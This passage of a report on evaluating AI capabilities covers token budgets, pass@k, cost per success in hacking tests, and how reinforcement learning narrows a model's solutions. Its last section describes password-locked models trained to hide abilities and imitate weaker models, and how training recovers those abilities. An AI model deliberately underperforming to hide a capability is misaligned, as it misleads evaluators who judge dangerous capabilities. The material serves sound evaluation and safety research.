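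An attempt may also end before it uses its full budget. The software ended an attempt once the model had submitted three or more equivalent answers in a row. On FrontierMath without feedback, 94% of attempts ended this way and 6% used up their 10 million tokens. On Terminal-Bench, 34% used up the budget. When a curve levels off because the model keeps giving the same answer, a larger cap won't help, but a prompt that pushes the model towards a different approach might. McFadyen and colleagues used a single general-purpose scaffold and describe their results as a conservative lower bound on what larger budgets can achieve.

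### Several answers in one attempt

In the same experiment, McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a model gained from submitting more than one answer within an attempt. They counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct.

| Test | Gain after first answer, without feedback | Gain with feedback | Answers needed for 90% of the gain, without / with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
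| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | 3 / 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |

On three of the tests, a model allowed only three or four answers would have achieved nearly all of the gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, stopping at three answers would have missed a good part of it. Feedback also made by far the largest difference on that test, and its effect was statistically clear only there and on SWE-Bench Pro. A model that learns its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another, while a model without feedback may keep returning to its first idea.

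The gains without feedback overstate what most users would get, because a user with several answers and no verifier doesn't know which to choose. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the last answer, scores fell on most tests. They fell most sharply on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct answer once they had it.

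Feedback that explains what went wrong can help a model more than only being told whether its attempt passed. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared four ways for Claude Sonnet 4 to use a fixed number of tokens on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens, generating several separate solutions and keeping the best solved 80% of the tasks, while revising one solution in response to feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, revision solved 93% and separate solutions 78%. With 20,000, the methods that used feedback solved about 98% to 100%, while separate solutions and longer reasoning without feedback had both levelled off well below that. Each task accounts for almost seven percentage points, but the reversal is too large for one or two tasks to explain.

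An evaluation should therefore give the model the feedback a real user would have. A hacking test that hid whether a login attempt had worked would make the model look weaker than it is, and a test that instantly showed whether a laboratory procedure would work would make it look stronger.

### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also used their recorded runs to compare one long attempt with ten short attempts that used the same total number of tokens. The table gives the average share of tasks solved at the largest budget and the total budget at which ten short attempts overtook one long one.

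| Test | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget where the curves cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Dividing the crossing points by ten gives the length at which a short attempt becomes worthwhile. This length is about 22,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and 2.3 to 3 million on SWE-Bench Pro. An attempt at a software task with fewer tokens than that usually ends before the model has understood the code and tested a change.

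The HealthBench gain is probably too high. A language model graded the answers, and the differences between its scores and those of two stronger graders had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale where 1 is full marks. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but errors don't cancel when one pass in ten attempts is enough. The pass mark was 0.38. A grader with normally distributed errors of that size would pass an answer that deserves 0.20 about 23% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would pass at least one of ten such answers 92% of the time. The errors clustered on particular questions, so the true distortion is smaller, but probably not zero. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable, since a similar check found only one false pass among 2,186 wrong answers.

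McFadyen and colleagues took their short attempts from the opening part of long runs, but an agent may work differently if it expects to have a day rather than a week (METR, 2026). A model told it had only a tenth of the tokens might have worked faster and done better. If so, the study's figures overstate both the value of a larger budget and the point at which short attempts start to outperform long ones.

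On all five tests, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into short attempts. This may be partly because they solve more tasks in a single run, leaving fewer for extra attempts to solve. That can't be the whole explanation, because on FrontierMath the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models often get more out of a long run. An evaluator who keeps using the short attempts that suited an older model may therefore underestimate its successor, no matter how many attempts they allow.

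### Finding an idea and carrying it out

Whether to split a budget into separate attempts depends on what limits the model. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) divides solving a problem into discovery (finding a workable strategy) and execution (carrying it out). It measures the budget in equal blocks of tokens and assumes that the model is equally likely to find a strategy in each block until it finds one. If the model can always finish within the block in which it finds the strategy, splitting the budget does not change its chance of solving the problem, because eight blocks give it eight chances at discovery whether they form one run or eight.

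Now suppose that execution takes three blocks, including the one in which the model finds the strategy, and that the chance of discovery is 5% per block. In a single run of eight blocks, the model succeeds if it finds the strategy in any of the first six, which has a 26% chance. In two runs of four blocks, it must find the strategy in the first two blocks of either run, so the chance falls to 19%. Four runs of two blocks always fail because each run is too short for execution. Hasan and colleagues prove that when discovery is rare and execution can take more than one block, a single long run is the best equal division of the budget.

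They tested the idea on 57 olympiad-level mathematics problems, using blocks of 200,000 output tokens. To measure execution separately, they gave each model a correct strategy in at most 25 words and recorded how long it took to complete the proof. GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 proofs in the first block and 168 within eight blocks. Almost all of its difficulty was in finding the strategy, so its short attempts predicted its long ones well. Claude Opus 4.8 more often needed extra time to complete a proof. Accounting for that extra time reduced the typical error in forecasting its long runs from 7.2 to 2.9 solved attempts out of 171.

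Evaluators could use this test when a model fails a dangerous task. If the model still runs out of tokens after they tell it a working strategy, the attempts are too short and repeating them won't help much. If it finishes quickly with the strategy, more attempts and longer attempts are both reasonable to try. Evaluators need to know a working strategy to run the test, and they usually do for exercises they built themselves.

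### When a long run stops paying

In a very long run, an agent can get stuck on a bad approach, a weakness that Hasan and colleagues' equations leave out. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or making a program faster. The problems have no pass mark, so an agent can keep improving its score for as long as it runs.

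The researchers compared these runs with independent attempts using Elo, the chess rating system, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If one side has ten independent attempts and the other has one, each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to produce the best result, so the odds are also ten to one. Ten times as many attempts are therefore worth 400 points on any problem of this kind. Several agents at first gained more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, but with all the problems combined, every agent was gaining less than that by the largest budgets. From then on, starting a new attempt would have used tokens better than continuing.

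For one agent on a packing problem, the turning point came at 38 million tokens. With a total of 100 million tokens, three medium-length runs beat one long run by 264 points and ten short runs by 355, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. Medium-length runs also did best on a second set of tasks. The turning point differed between problems, even within the same test, so evaluators can't measure it on one problem and assume it holds for others.

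These results suggest that an evaluator with a billion tokens should prefer ten runs of 100 million to one run of a billion, provided that 100 million is enough to finish the task. Shorter attempts can still fail to reveal a capability, because on a pass-or-fail task such as The Last Ones, a run that stops at 10 million tokens gets no credit for partial progress.

### Which tasks count as within reach

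McFadyen and colleagues define a model's reach as the share of tasks it solves in at least two of five runs, a threshold meant to exclude lucky successes. Newer models had greater reach on all five main tests and on the hacking exercises, with the largest increases on FrontierMath and hacking. The number of tokens they needed improved less consistently.

The two-in-five rule is reasonable for comparing models but too strict for ruling out a dangerous capability. A task that a model solves 20% of the time would meet the rule in only 26% of evaluations, but an attacker who made 20 attempts at the same task would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators who use reach in a safety assessment should therefore separately list the tasks that the model solved only once and examine how it solved them.

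Newer models can complete harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, so a fixed budget can hide more of what a newer model can do. UK AISI estimated the length of hacking task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Measured progress over the past year was also about 60% faster with the larger budget. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

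### Cost per success as a guide

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* suggests one way to choose when to stop raising the budget. UK AISI and the security company Irregular each ran its own private hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size required twice as large a budget increase as the one before.

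A single attempt at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A hundred attempts at one task would cost about $1,000, and a hundred at each of 71 tasks about $71,000. UK AISI says its samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets help but too small to measure success rates precisely. It also can't say how much of the effect came from the scaffold.

An average success rate isn't enough to determine whether longer attempts or more attempts are better, because pass@k has to be calculated separately for each task. UK AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. One long attempt uses as many tokens as 25 short ones. If those are the model's rates on a single task, the 25 short attempts are better, with a 72% chance of at least one success. If the model always solves 5% of the tasks with 2 million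 tokens and never solves the others, 25 short attempts at each task still solve only 5% of them.

Irregular proposes cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at each of three budgets, at 20 cents per million tokens. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the attempts cost $200 and one succeeds, or $200 per success. With 30 million, they cost $600 and 12 succeed, or $50 per success. With 50 million, they cost $1,000 and 14 succeed, or about $71 per success. The cost per success falls at first because more attempts have enough tokens to finish, then rises because the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. UK AISI and Irregular both found this dip in their data on difficult tasks, and suggest that evaluators look for it when setting a budget.

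The dip in cost per success is a good estimate of what an attacker would pay, because if attempts are independent, cost per success equals the average total spent by someone who keeps trying until one works. On Zero Energy, where every completed run succeeded, the median cost was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for the slightly older GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security. Such figures go out of date quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra's successful attacks on real software already cost much less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, at the same price per token.

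This method is a poor guide to whether a capability is absent. In the example above, an evaluator who settled on 30 million tokens would miss the later successes, which may be the only ones on some tasks. A task with no successes has no cost per success, so evaluators can't use the method to decide whether they stopped too soon. For that decision, UK AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising as its budget grows. A dangerous task would need its own check, because overall reach can stop rising while one important task is still a few million tokens from its first success.

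Readers can't apply any of these checks if evaluators don't publish their limits. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that reported results on the seven tests, including model developers' own announcements. Of these, 42 gave no token limit and 34 didn't report how many independent attempts the model had at each task.

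## Comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning

Allowing more attempts helps a model use the abilities it has, but training changes those abilities. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually raises a model's single-attempt score, sometimes several-fold, but on a few tasks it can lower the success rate almost to zero. An evaluator who tests only the finished model may see it fail every time on a task that an earlier version could do.

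### How RLVR changes success rates

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the main training algorithms. The most common one in the studies below is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which works roughly like this:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, often eight.
2. A verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
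3. The software calculates each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The software adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and attempts with a negative advantage become less probable.

The adjusted model then makes a new group of attempts, and the process repeats.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. A single success in eight has an advantage of 2.65, so a rare success has a strong effect. But if all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. This happens 85% of the time on a task with a 2% success rate, but only 6% of the time on a task with a 30% success rate.

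Continued training on easier tasks may help the model with a hard task that needs the same skills, or it may make the model less likely to use the method that the hard task needs.

Different solutions to the same task compete more directly, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Suppose a model succeeds by one method in 20% of attempts and by another in 2%. A group of eight attempts has an 83% chance of including the common method and a 15% chance of including the rare one. If training raises the common method to 95%, the rare method and all the failures together make up the other 5%. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) shows under simplified assumptions that as a solution becomes rarer, its chance of appearing in a group and its expected influence on training both approach zero.

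### How the better model can become the worse one

Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time on half the tasks in a test set and 2% of the time on the other half. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0.05%.

| Attempts at each task | Solved at least once, before training | Solved at least once, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 5 | 46% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
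| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 52% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 70% |

With one attempt per task, the model trained with reinforcement learning solves far more tasks than the starting model, but with seven or more attempts the starting model solves more. Researchers call the point where the two models' pass@k curves meet a crossover. On one hard task, a user would need 35 attempts for an even chance of success with the starting model and 1,386 with the trained model.

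### Evidence that training loses solvable problems

Yue and colleagues compared starting models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They used mathematics, programming and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems when allowed few attempts, but the starting models typically overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the largest starting model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, one starting model solved 23 at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

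The drop in pass@256 was small at first and grew with training. In a run tested on 821 new problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1% in the first 150 training steps, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, a difference of about seven problems. By step 450, pass@1 had gained only another three points, but pass@256 had fallen to 63.9%. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the same problems, three of the trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the starting model, so even within this study the starting model doesn't always overtake the trained one by 256 attempts.

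Some published crossovers may be noise. The points on a pass@k curve are calculated from the same attempts, so bad luck can lower a whole stretch of the curve. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Chen Yang, 2026) accepts a crossover only if the trained model is clearly ahead of the base model at some small k and clearly behind it at a larger one, using error bars that cover the whole curve at once. At the usual token limits, one of nine publicly available trained models narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for testing nine models. Yue and colleagues had analysed four of the nine.

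The losses may still be real, because the test could easily have missed them. For one pair of models, a test of 1,000 problems with 256 attempts each would have detected a loss of the estimated size only 21% of the time.

Chen Yang then ran a cleaner test on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts at each and a limit of about 32,000 tokens per attempt. Two small models clearly fell behind their starting models as the number of attempts increased. DeepScaleR led by 7.6 percentage points with one attempt but trailed by 2.0 with 128, and ProRL went from 11.4 points ahead to 2.1 behind. Two larger models, AceReason and Skywork, showed no clear loss.

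Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on each problem, allowing up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and up to 16,384 at some logic puzzles. Out of 3,404 problems, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its starting model never solved and failed on 175 that its starting model had solved. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain a gap this large.

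Every model that Wu and colleagues tested lost more problems than it gained after reinforcement learning. The differences were smaller for the larger models, and some could be due to chance. Phi4-Reason-Plus, for example, gained 16 problems and lost 23.

### What happens on the lost problems

In the worked example, training lowers the model's success rate on every hard task, but Chen Yang found that on real hard problems it raises the rate for some and lowers it for others. ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

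The same split appeared among the 27 problems that the starting model had solved exactly once. DeepScaleR failed every attempt at 59% of them and ProRL at 44%, but on the rest their success rates were typically about seven times the starting model's. Some of these apparent losses are due to chance, since a problem with a success rate of 1 in 128 has a 37% chance of going unsolved in 128 new attempts.

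Each of the two models lost 33 of the 1,060 problems, or 3.1%. Chen Yang found that removing these problems also removed the crossover, but this is partly true by definition, because with all 128 attempts counted, the trained model's deficit equals the number of problems it lost minus the number it gained. An earlier test of ProRL, in which it lost 22 problems, gives better evidence that some losses are real. When Yang gave it 4,352 attempts at each of the 22, it still failed to solve 13, so its success rate on each of those is below about 0.07%.

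On the lost problems, more than 99% of the models' attempts ended normally with an answer, so the models weren't running out of tokens. Over half of the attempts gave the same wrong answer. Chen Yang also gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution to nine problems it had persistently failed. ProRL never succeeded when given the first 128 tokens, and it succeeded only 17% of the time when given 4,096 tokens, which was nearly the whole solution.

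Zhou and Li (2026) found in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* that a much smaller hint was enough in Countdown, a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 with 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every valid solution, so the researchers could tell whether a model had failed to start a solution or failed to complete one.

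In one experiment, researchers trained a small Qwen model with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while pass@256 fell from 59.6% to 38.5%. Even with 2,048 attempts at each problem, the later version failed to solve 33 problems that the earlier one had solved. It also found far fewer of the possible solutions to the problems that both versions solved.

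The later version of the model could still complete many solutions that it no longer started on its own. Zhou and Li examined 28 opening moves that led to valid solutions at training step 50 but never appeared in 320 attempts per problem at step 275. When they supplied the opening number and operation, the step-275 version completed a solution 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the step-50 version. On the lost problems, inserting a workable opening into a failed attempt produced a valid solution 18% of the time.

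The two hint experiments probably had different results because their tasks differ. A Countdown puzzle is nearly finished after its first operation, whereas a competition problem gives a model many later chances to return to the wrong answer. Chen Yang also chose problems that had gone unsolved in thousands of attempts. Success with a short hint can therefore show that a model still has a capability, but failure with the hint doesn't show that the model has lost it.

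Training can also reduce the variety of a model's solutions without lowering pass@k. D'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a set of tasks that each have several correct solutions, with a program that identifies which one a model found. They measure the chance that two correct attempts use different solutions. If a model's successes are split evenly between two solutions, the chance is 50%, and if they are split 90 to 10, it is 18%.

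For a small Qwen model, this figure fell in 14 of 15 comparisons before and after RLVR. On the Python tasks, the model solved 73 of 128 problems in more than one way before training, but only 22 after training in one set-up. d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not compare it with an earlier version. It answered correctly in all 1,024 attempts at a set of graph-colouring problems, but 95% of pairs of correct answers to the same problem were identical. In 512 attempts at each Python problem, it found between one and four of the several hundred possible solutions.

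A model that loses alternative solutions during reinforcement learning could look less capable than its starting model in a hacking exercise if the evaluators block its preferred route.

### Evidence that training adds successes

The best-known argument against narrowing comes from the ProRL project (2025), which trained models for unusually long periods. According to Wu and colleagues, its developers argued that narrowing appears mainly in fields where the starting model was already well trained, and that RLVR can greatly expand what a model solves in other fields. Wu's study, which four of the ProRL researchers also worked on, partly supports this argument. Of the 48 problems that the second version of ProRL gained, 39 were outside mathematics, and the first version kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle up to the largest number of attempts shown. But outside mathematics the second version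 also lost 113 problems, so it solved fewer there than its starting model.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that RLVR added 30 and 23 solvable problems on two editions of a programming test. The starting model had failed all 64 attempts at each of these problems, which is consistent with a success rate of up to 4.6%. The training may therefore have made rare successes common, but that would still matter to anyone who can make only a few attempts.

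The most striking gains are in *AUXSPEC*, in which Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write formal descriptions of what a program should do. They first fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples and then applied reinforcement learning, which raised pass@1 from 18.7% to 65.7% on 300 problems and pass@256 from 85.7% to about 96.3%. Within 256 attempts, the final model solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model did not, and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved. The final model also scored higher with eight attempts than the fine-tuned model did with 256.

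The reward may help explain this result. In 37% of the groups for this task, no attempt fully succeeded, so the model would have learned nothing from them with a right-or-wrong reward. Wang and colleagues gave partial credit, for example to output that ran but failed some tests, so rewards differed within 88% of those groups. They also had the model repair its failed attempts. Part of the reward came from language-model judges, which makes this a looser form of RLVR than the others. The judges also helped score the final test, but human reviewers agreed with 90 of 100 accepted answers, so grading errors probably don't explain a 33-to-1 difference.

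Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, asks where the single-attempt gains come from. The study compares 20 trained models with their starting models and divides each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing means giving an answer before the tokens run out.
- Reliability means being right more often once finished.
- Reach means solving problems that the other model finished eight times and got wrong every time. Problems that only the starting model solves count against the trained one.

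For example, a model that finishes 60% of its attempts and is right in 70% of those has a score of 42%. If training raises the finishing rate to 80% and changes nothing else, the score rises to 56%, although the model is no better at solving the problems.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the changes. In 16 of the 20 pairs, the starting model almost always finished within the token limit used in training, and in all 16 the trained model was more reliable on physics problems. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Shan Yang checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem and confirmed only five. In most of the others, the starting model solved the problem when given more attempts.

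Eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a starting model can't solve a problem, so this definition of reach probably counts too many problems as new. Because overcounting would inflate the result, the small result is more convincing. But the study can't show which model would lead after hundreds of attempts, and it covers only physics and mathematics.

### Why the results differ

The results look less contradictory side by side in a table. Each row compares a trained model with an earlier version of itself, and a positive number means the trained model did better.

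| Study and model | Change with one attempt (percentage points) | Change with many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | +18.1 | −5.2 at k = 256 |
| Chen Yang, ProRL, mathematics | +11.4 | −2.1 at k = 128 |
| Chen Yang, AceReason-7B, mathematics | +5.3 | +0.8 at k = 128 |
| Zhou and Li, Countdown, start to step 275 | +28.4 | +15.7 at k = 256 |
| Zhou and Li, Countdown, step 50 to step 275 | +23.4 | −21.1 at k = 256 |
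| Wang and colleagues, formal specifications | +47.0 | +10.7 at k = 256 |

The two Countdown rows come from the same training run. The untrained model produced a correctly formatted answer less than 3% of the time, so it could solve far more puzzles after the first 50 steps. Over the next 225 steps, it lost the ability to solve some of them. So whether training appears to expand or narrow the range of puzzles the model can solve depends on which version the researchers treat as the starting point.

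Training length mattered in mathematics too. Wu and colleagues followed a small DeepSeek model through 300 training steps. Its pass@256 on olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%, and the number of problems it could no longer solve rose from 22 at step 30 to 61 at the end. On two harder tests, it solved more problems than the starting model partway through training but fewer by the end. ProRL's long training also led to some losses, but it shows that they don't have to keep growing this fast.

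The gain from training depends on the starting model and the task, because training has more to add when the starting model rarely gives a usable answer. One small Qwen model failed to finish 78% of its attempts at a set of mathematics problems, and its trained version was 38 points ahead even with 128 attempts. *AUXSPEC* also began with a model that was new to an unusual task. On common mathematics tests, a starting model with enough attempts may already solve nearly everything, so training has little room to raise its score and much more room to lower it.

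Changing only the token budget can reverse a result. When Chen Yang gave DeepScaleR and its starting model 8,000 tokens per attempt, the starting model ran out of tokens in 31% of attempts and DeepScaleR in 12%, and DeepScaleR led at every number of attempts (k) up to 64. With 32,000 tokens and the same 1,000 problems, the starting model clearly overtook DeepScaleR at higher k because it could now finish its attempts. On programming tasks with only 2,000 tokens, the trained models instead ran out more often and fell behind at every k.

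Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards ever creates an ability or only makes rare successes more common. Yue and colleagues take the second view, partly because their starting model assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions. The starting model's failures can't settle the question, however many there are. Evaluators don't need to settle it, though, because an attacker who succeeds half the time is equally dangerous either way.

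### Ways to keep rare solutions

One remedy is to reward a group of attempts if any of them succeeds, instead of rewarding each attempt separately. Shan Yang notes that several methods do this by changing the advantages within a group. A small increase in the success rate p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times as much. With k = 8, this factor is 6.9 for a task with a 2% success rate and 0.66 for one with a 30% rate, so training puts about ten times as much weight on the harder task. These methods still can't learn from a group with no successes.

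Larger groups of attempts are more likely to include rare successes, but Yue and colleagues found that increasing the group size from eight to 32 improved pass@k only slightly. Even with 32 attempts, a model with a 2% success rate on a task has about a 50% chance of failing every time.

Replay stores successful attempts and keeps training the model on them, so it can preserve only solutions the model has already found. D'Aliberti and colleagues save one example of each correct solution and give all the examples for a problem equal weight, however often each solution appears in new attempts. In their experiments, this improved pass@8 and the variety of correct solutions for models of three sizes.

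Many developers also add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The usual penalty, a form of KL divergence, is averaged over the trained model's outputs, so a solution the model has almost stopped producing barely affects it. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, adding this penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Averaging over the starting model's outputs instead would penalise lost solutions much more heavily, because the penalty would grow without limit as a solution's probability approached zero. This version would also tend to preserve the starting model's mistakes.

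Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, seems to preserve more variety than reinforcement learning. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced the number of different wrong solution paths, while fine-tuning increased the number of correct ones. Chen Yang trained versions of one small model both ways and tested them on 3,000 problems. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts and trailed it by 10 to 17 problems at 4,096, although only one of these crossovers met the strict standard. The fine-tuned version led the starting model by 24 problems at 4,096 attempts. With a single attempt, it gained only about half as much as the GRPO versions, which may be why developers accept some loss of variety.

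### Testing earlier versions

A pass@k curve that levels off does not establish that the remaining tasks are beyond the model. In the worked example, the trained model's curve is almost flat, rising from 50% of tasks solved with five attempts to 52% with a hundred, but the starting model would solve 93% with a hundred attempts.

The difference can be even larger on a single task. An evaluator who gave ProRL 128 attempts at the AIME problem it could no longer solve would correctly put its success rate below 2.3%. The starting model had solved the same problem in 11% of its attempts, and would almost certainly solve it at least once in another 128. If the task were dangerous, the conclusion that ProRL lacks the capability would be true, but applying it to the starting model would be badly wrong.

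Evaluators need to know which versions of a model an attacker could use. If the developer offers only the finished model through a website, its success rate is the one that matters for misuse by customers. If the developer also publishes the starting model, as the developers of Qwen and Llama do, or if someone could steal an earlier version, evaluators should also test that version on the most dangerous tasks.

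They can do this without doubling the number of attempts. In the worked example, 50 attempts with each version would solve 82% of the tasks at least once, compared with 52% for 100 attempts with the trained model alone. Zhou and Li divided 64 attempts equally between steps 50 and 275 of their Countdown model. The share of all valid solutions found rose from 11% to 21%, although the average success rate per attempt fell from 28% to 16%.

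The starting model isn't always the best one to add to an evaluation. It may fail because it can't follow the required format or use the tools, especially in long hacking exercises. In the Countdown run, pass@256 was 23% at the start, 60% at step 50 and 39% at the end. Evaluators who tested only the first and last versions would have seen an improvement but missed the step-50 version, which solved the most puzzles.

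## Experiments that train a model to show what it can do

If a model keeps failing, evaluators can give it more attempts, or they can train it on similar tasks and test it again. Extra attempts do little if the model consistently refuses or answers the way a much weaker model would, but training may change that behavior. An attacker can also train the model if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), if someone steals them, or if the developer lets customers fine-tune it on their own examples.

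### Too rare to use but common enough to train on

In RLVR, a group of attempts that all fail teaches the model nothing. The chance that a group of G attempts is useful is therefore pass@k with k = G:

1 − (1 − p)^G

A group in which every attempt succeeds is no use either, but that almost never happens when p is small.

A user needs the model to succeed on one particular task, whereas someone training a model can collect successes from thousands of practice problems, and each success can make the next more likely. The table assumes 10,000 practice problems, all with the same success rate, and eight attempts at each.

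| Success rate per attempt | User's chance of a success in ten attempts | Chance that a group of eight contains a success | Expected useful groups out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 57% | 5,695 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 7.7% | 773 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 80 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.08% | 8 |

If a model succeeded on 0.1% of attempts, most users would give up, and an evaluator who made 100 attempts at one problem would see only failures 90% of the time. The model would still produce about 80 useful groups in one pass through the practice problems.

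Failures alone can hardly rule this out. The expected number of useful groups in 10,000 is below one only if the success rate is below about 1 in 80,000, and by the rule of three an evaluator would need roughly 240,000 straight failures to show that. One pass through the practice problems takes 80,000 attempts, so trying the training can take fewer attempts than showing that it would have no successes to learn from.

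The calculation assumes a reliable verifier and practice problems that require the same skill as the dangerous task. It also assumes that the model didn't succeed by guessing. If it did, training will mostly reinforce guessing.

### Models with an ability hidden on purpose

When training doesn't raise a model's score, evaluators can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the training failed to bring it out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by testing models whose abilities they had deliberately hidden. They trained each model to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover. They then trained the models without the password and measured how much of that ability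 came back.

The main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On the first three, which need long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a long answer carries more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

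The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their hidden level, however many demonstrations they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this result weakens the conclusions of tests like Anthropic's, which checked Claude 3 for dangerous skills after training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

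Training on demonstrations from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the others, and this mostly held even when each branch had its own password. Demonstrations from a subject that the researchers had never locked helped much less. This is a problem for evaluators who would rather train a model on harmless tasks than on dangerous ones.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for tasks where nobody can write a good demonstration but a program can identify a good answer. In one of their methods, expert iteration, the model answers 640 problems once each, and the researchers train it to imitate the best 64 answers. If 1% of the answers are correct, about six of the 64 will be, or 10%. A model that copied this mixture exactly would go from 1% to 10% in one round and to nearly 100% in the next. Real models copy less exactly, but the gains still compound. At a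 success rate of 0.01%, though, 94% of rounds would contain no correct answers, so the model would be trained only on wrong ones.

The results fit this arithmetic. Expert iteration recovered most of the hidden ability at programming and at explaining faults. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so weak at mathematics that the locked model rarely produced good solutions. When the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered none of the ability.

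An ability that nobody hid on purpose may be harder to bring out than one hidden deliberately. Greenblatt and colleagues had specifically trained the strong performance into most of their models, so it was easy to bring out once the lock was removed. In a toy experiment, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later.

### Newer comparisons of methods

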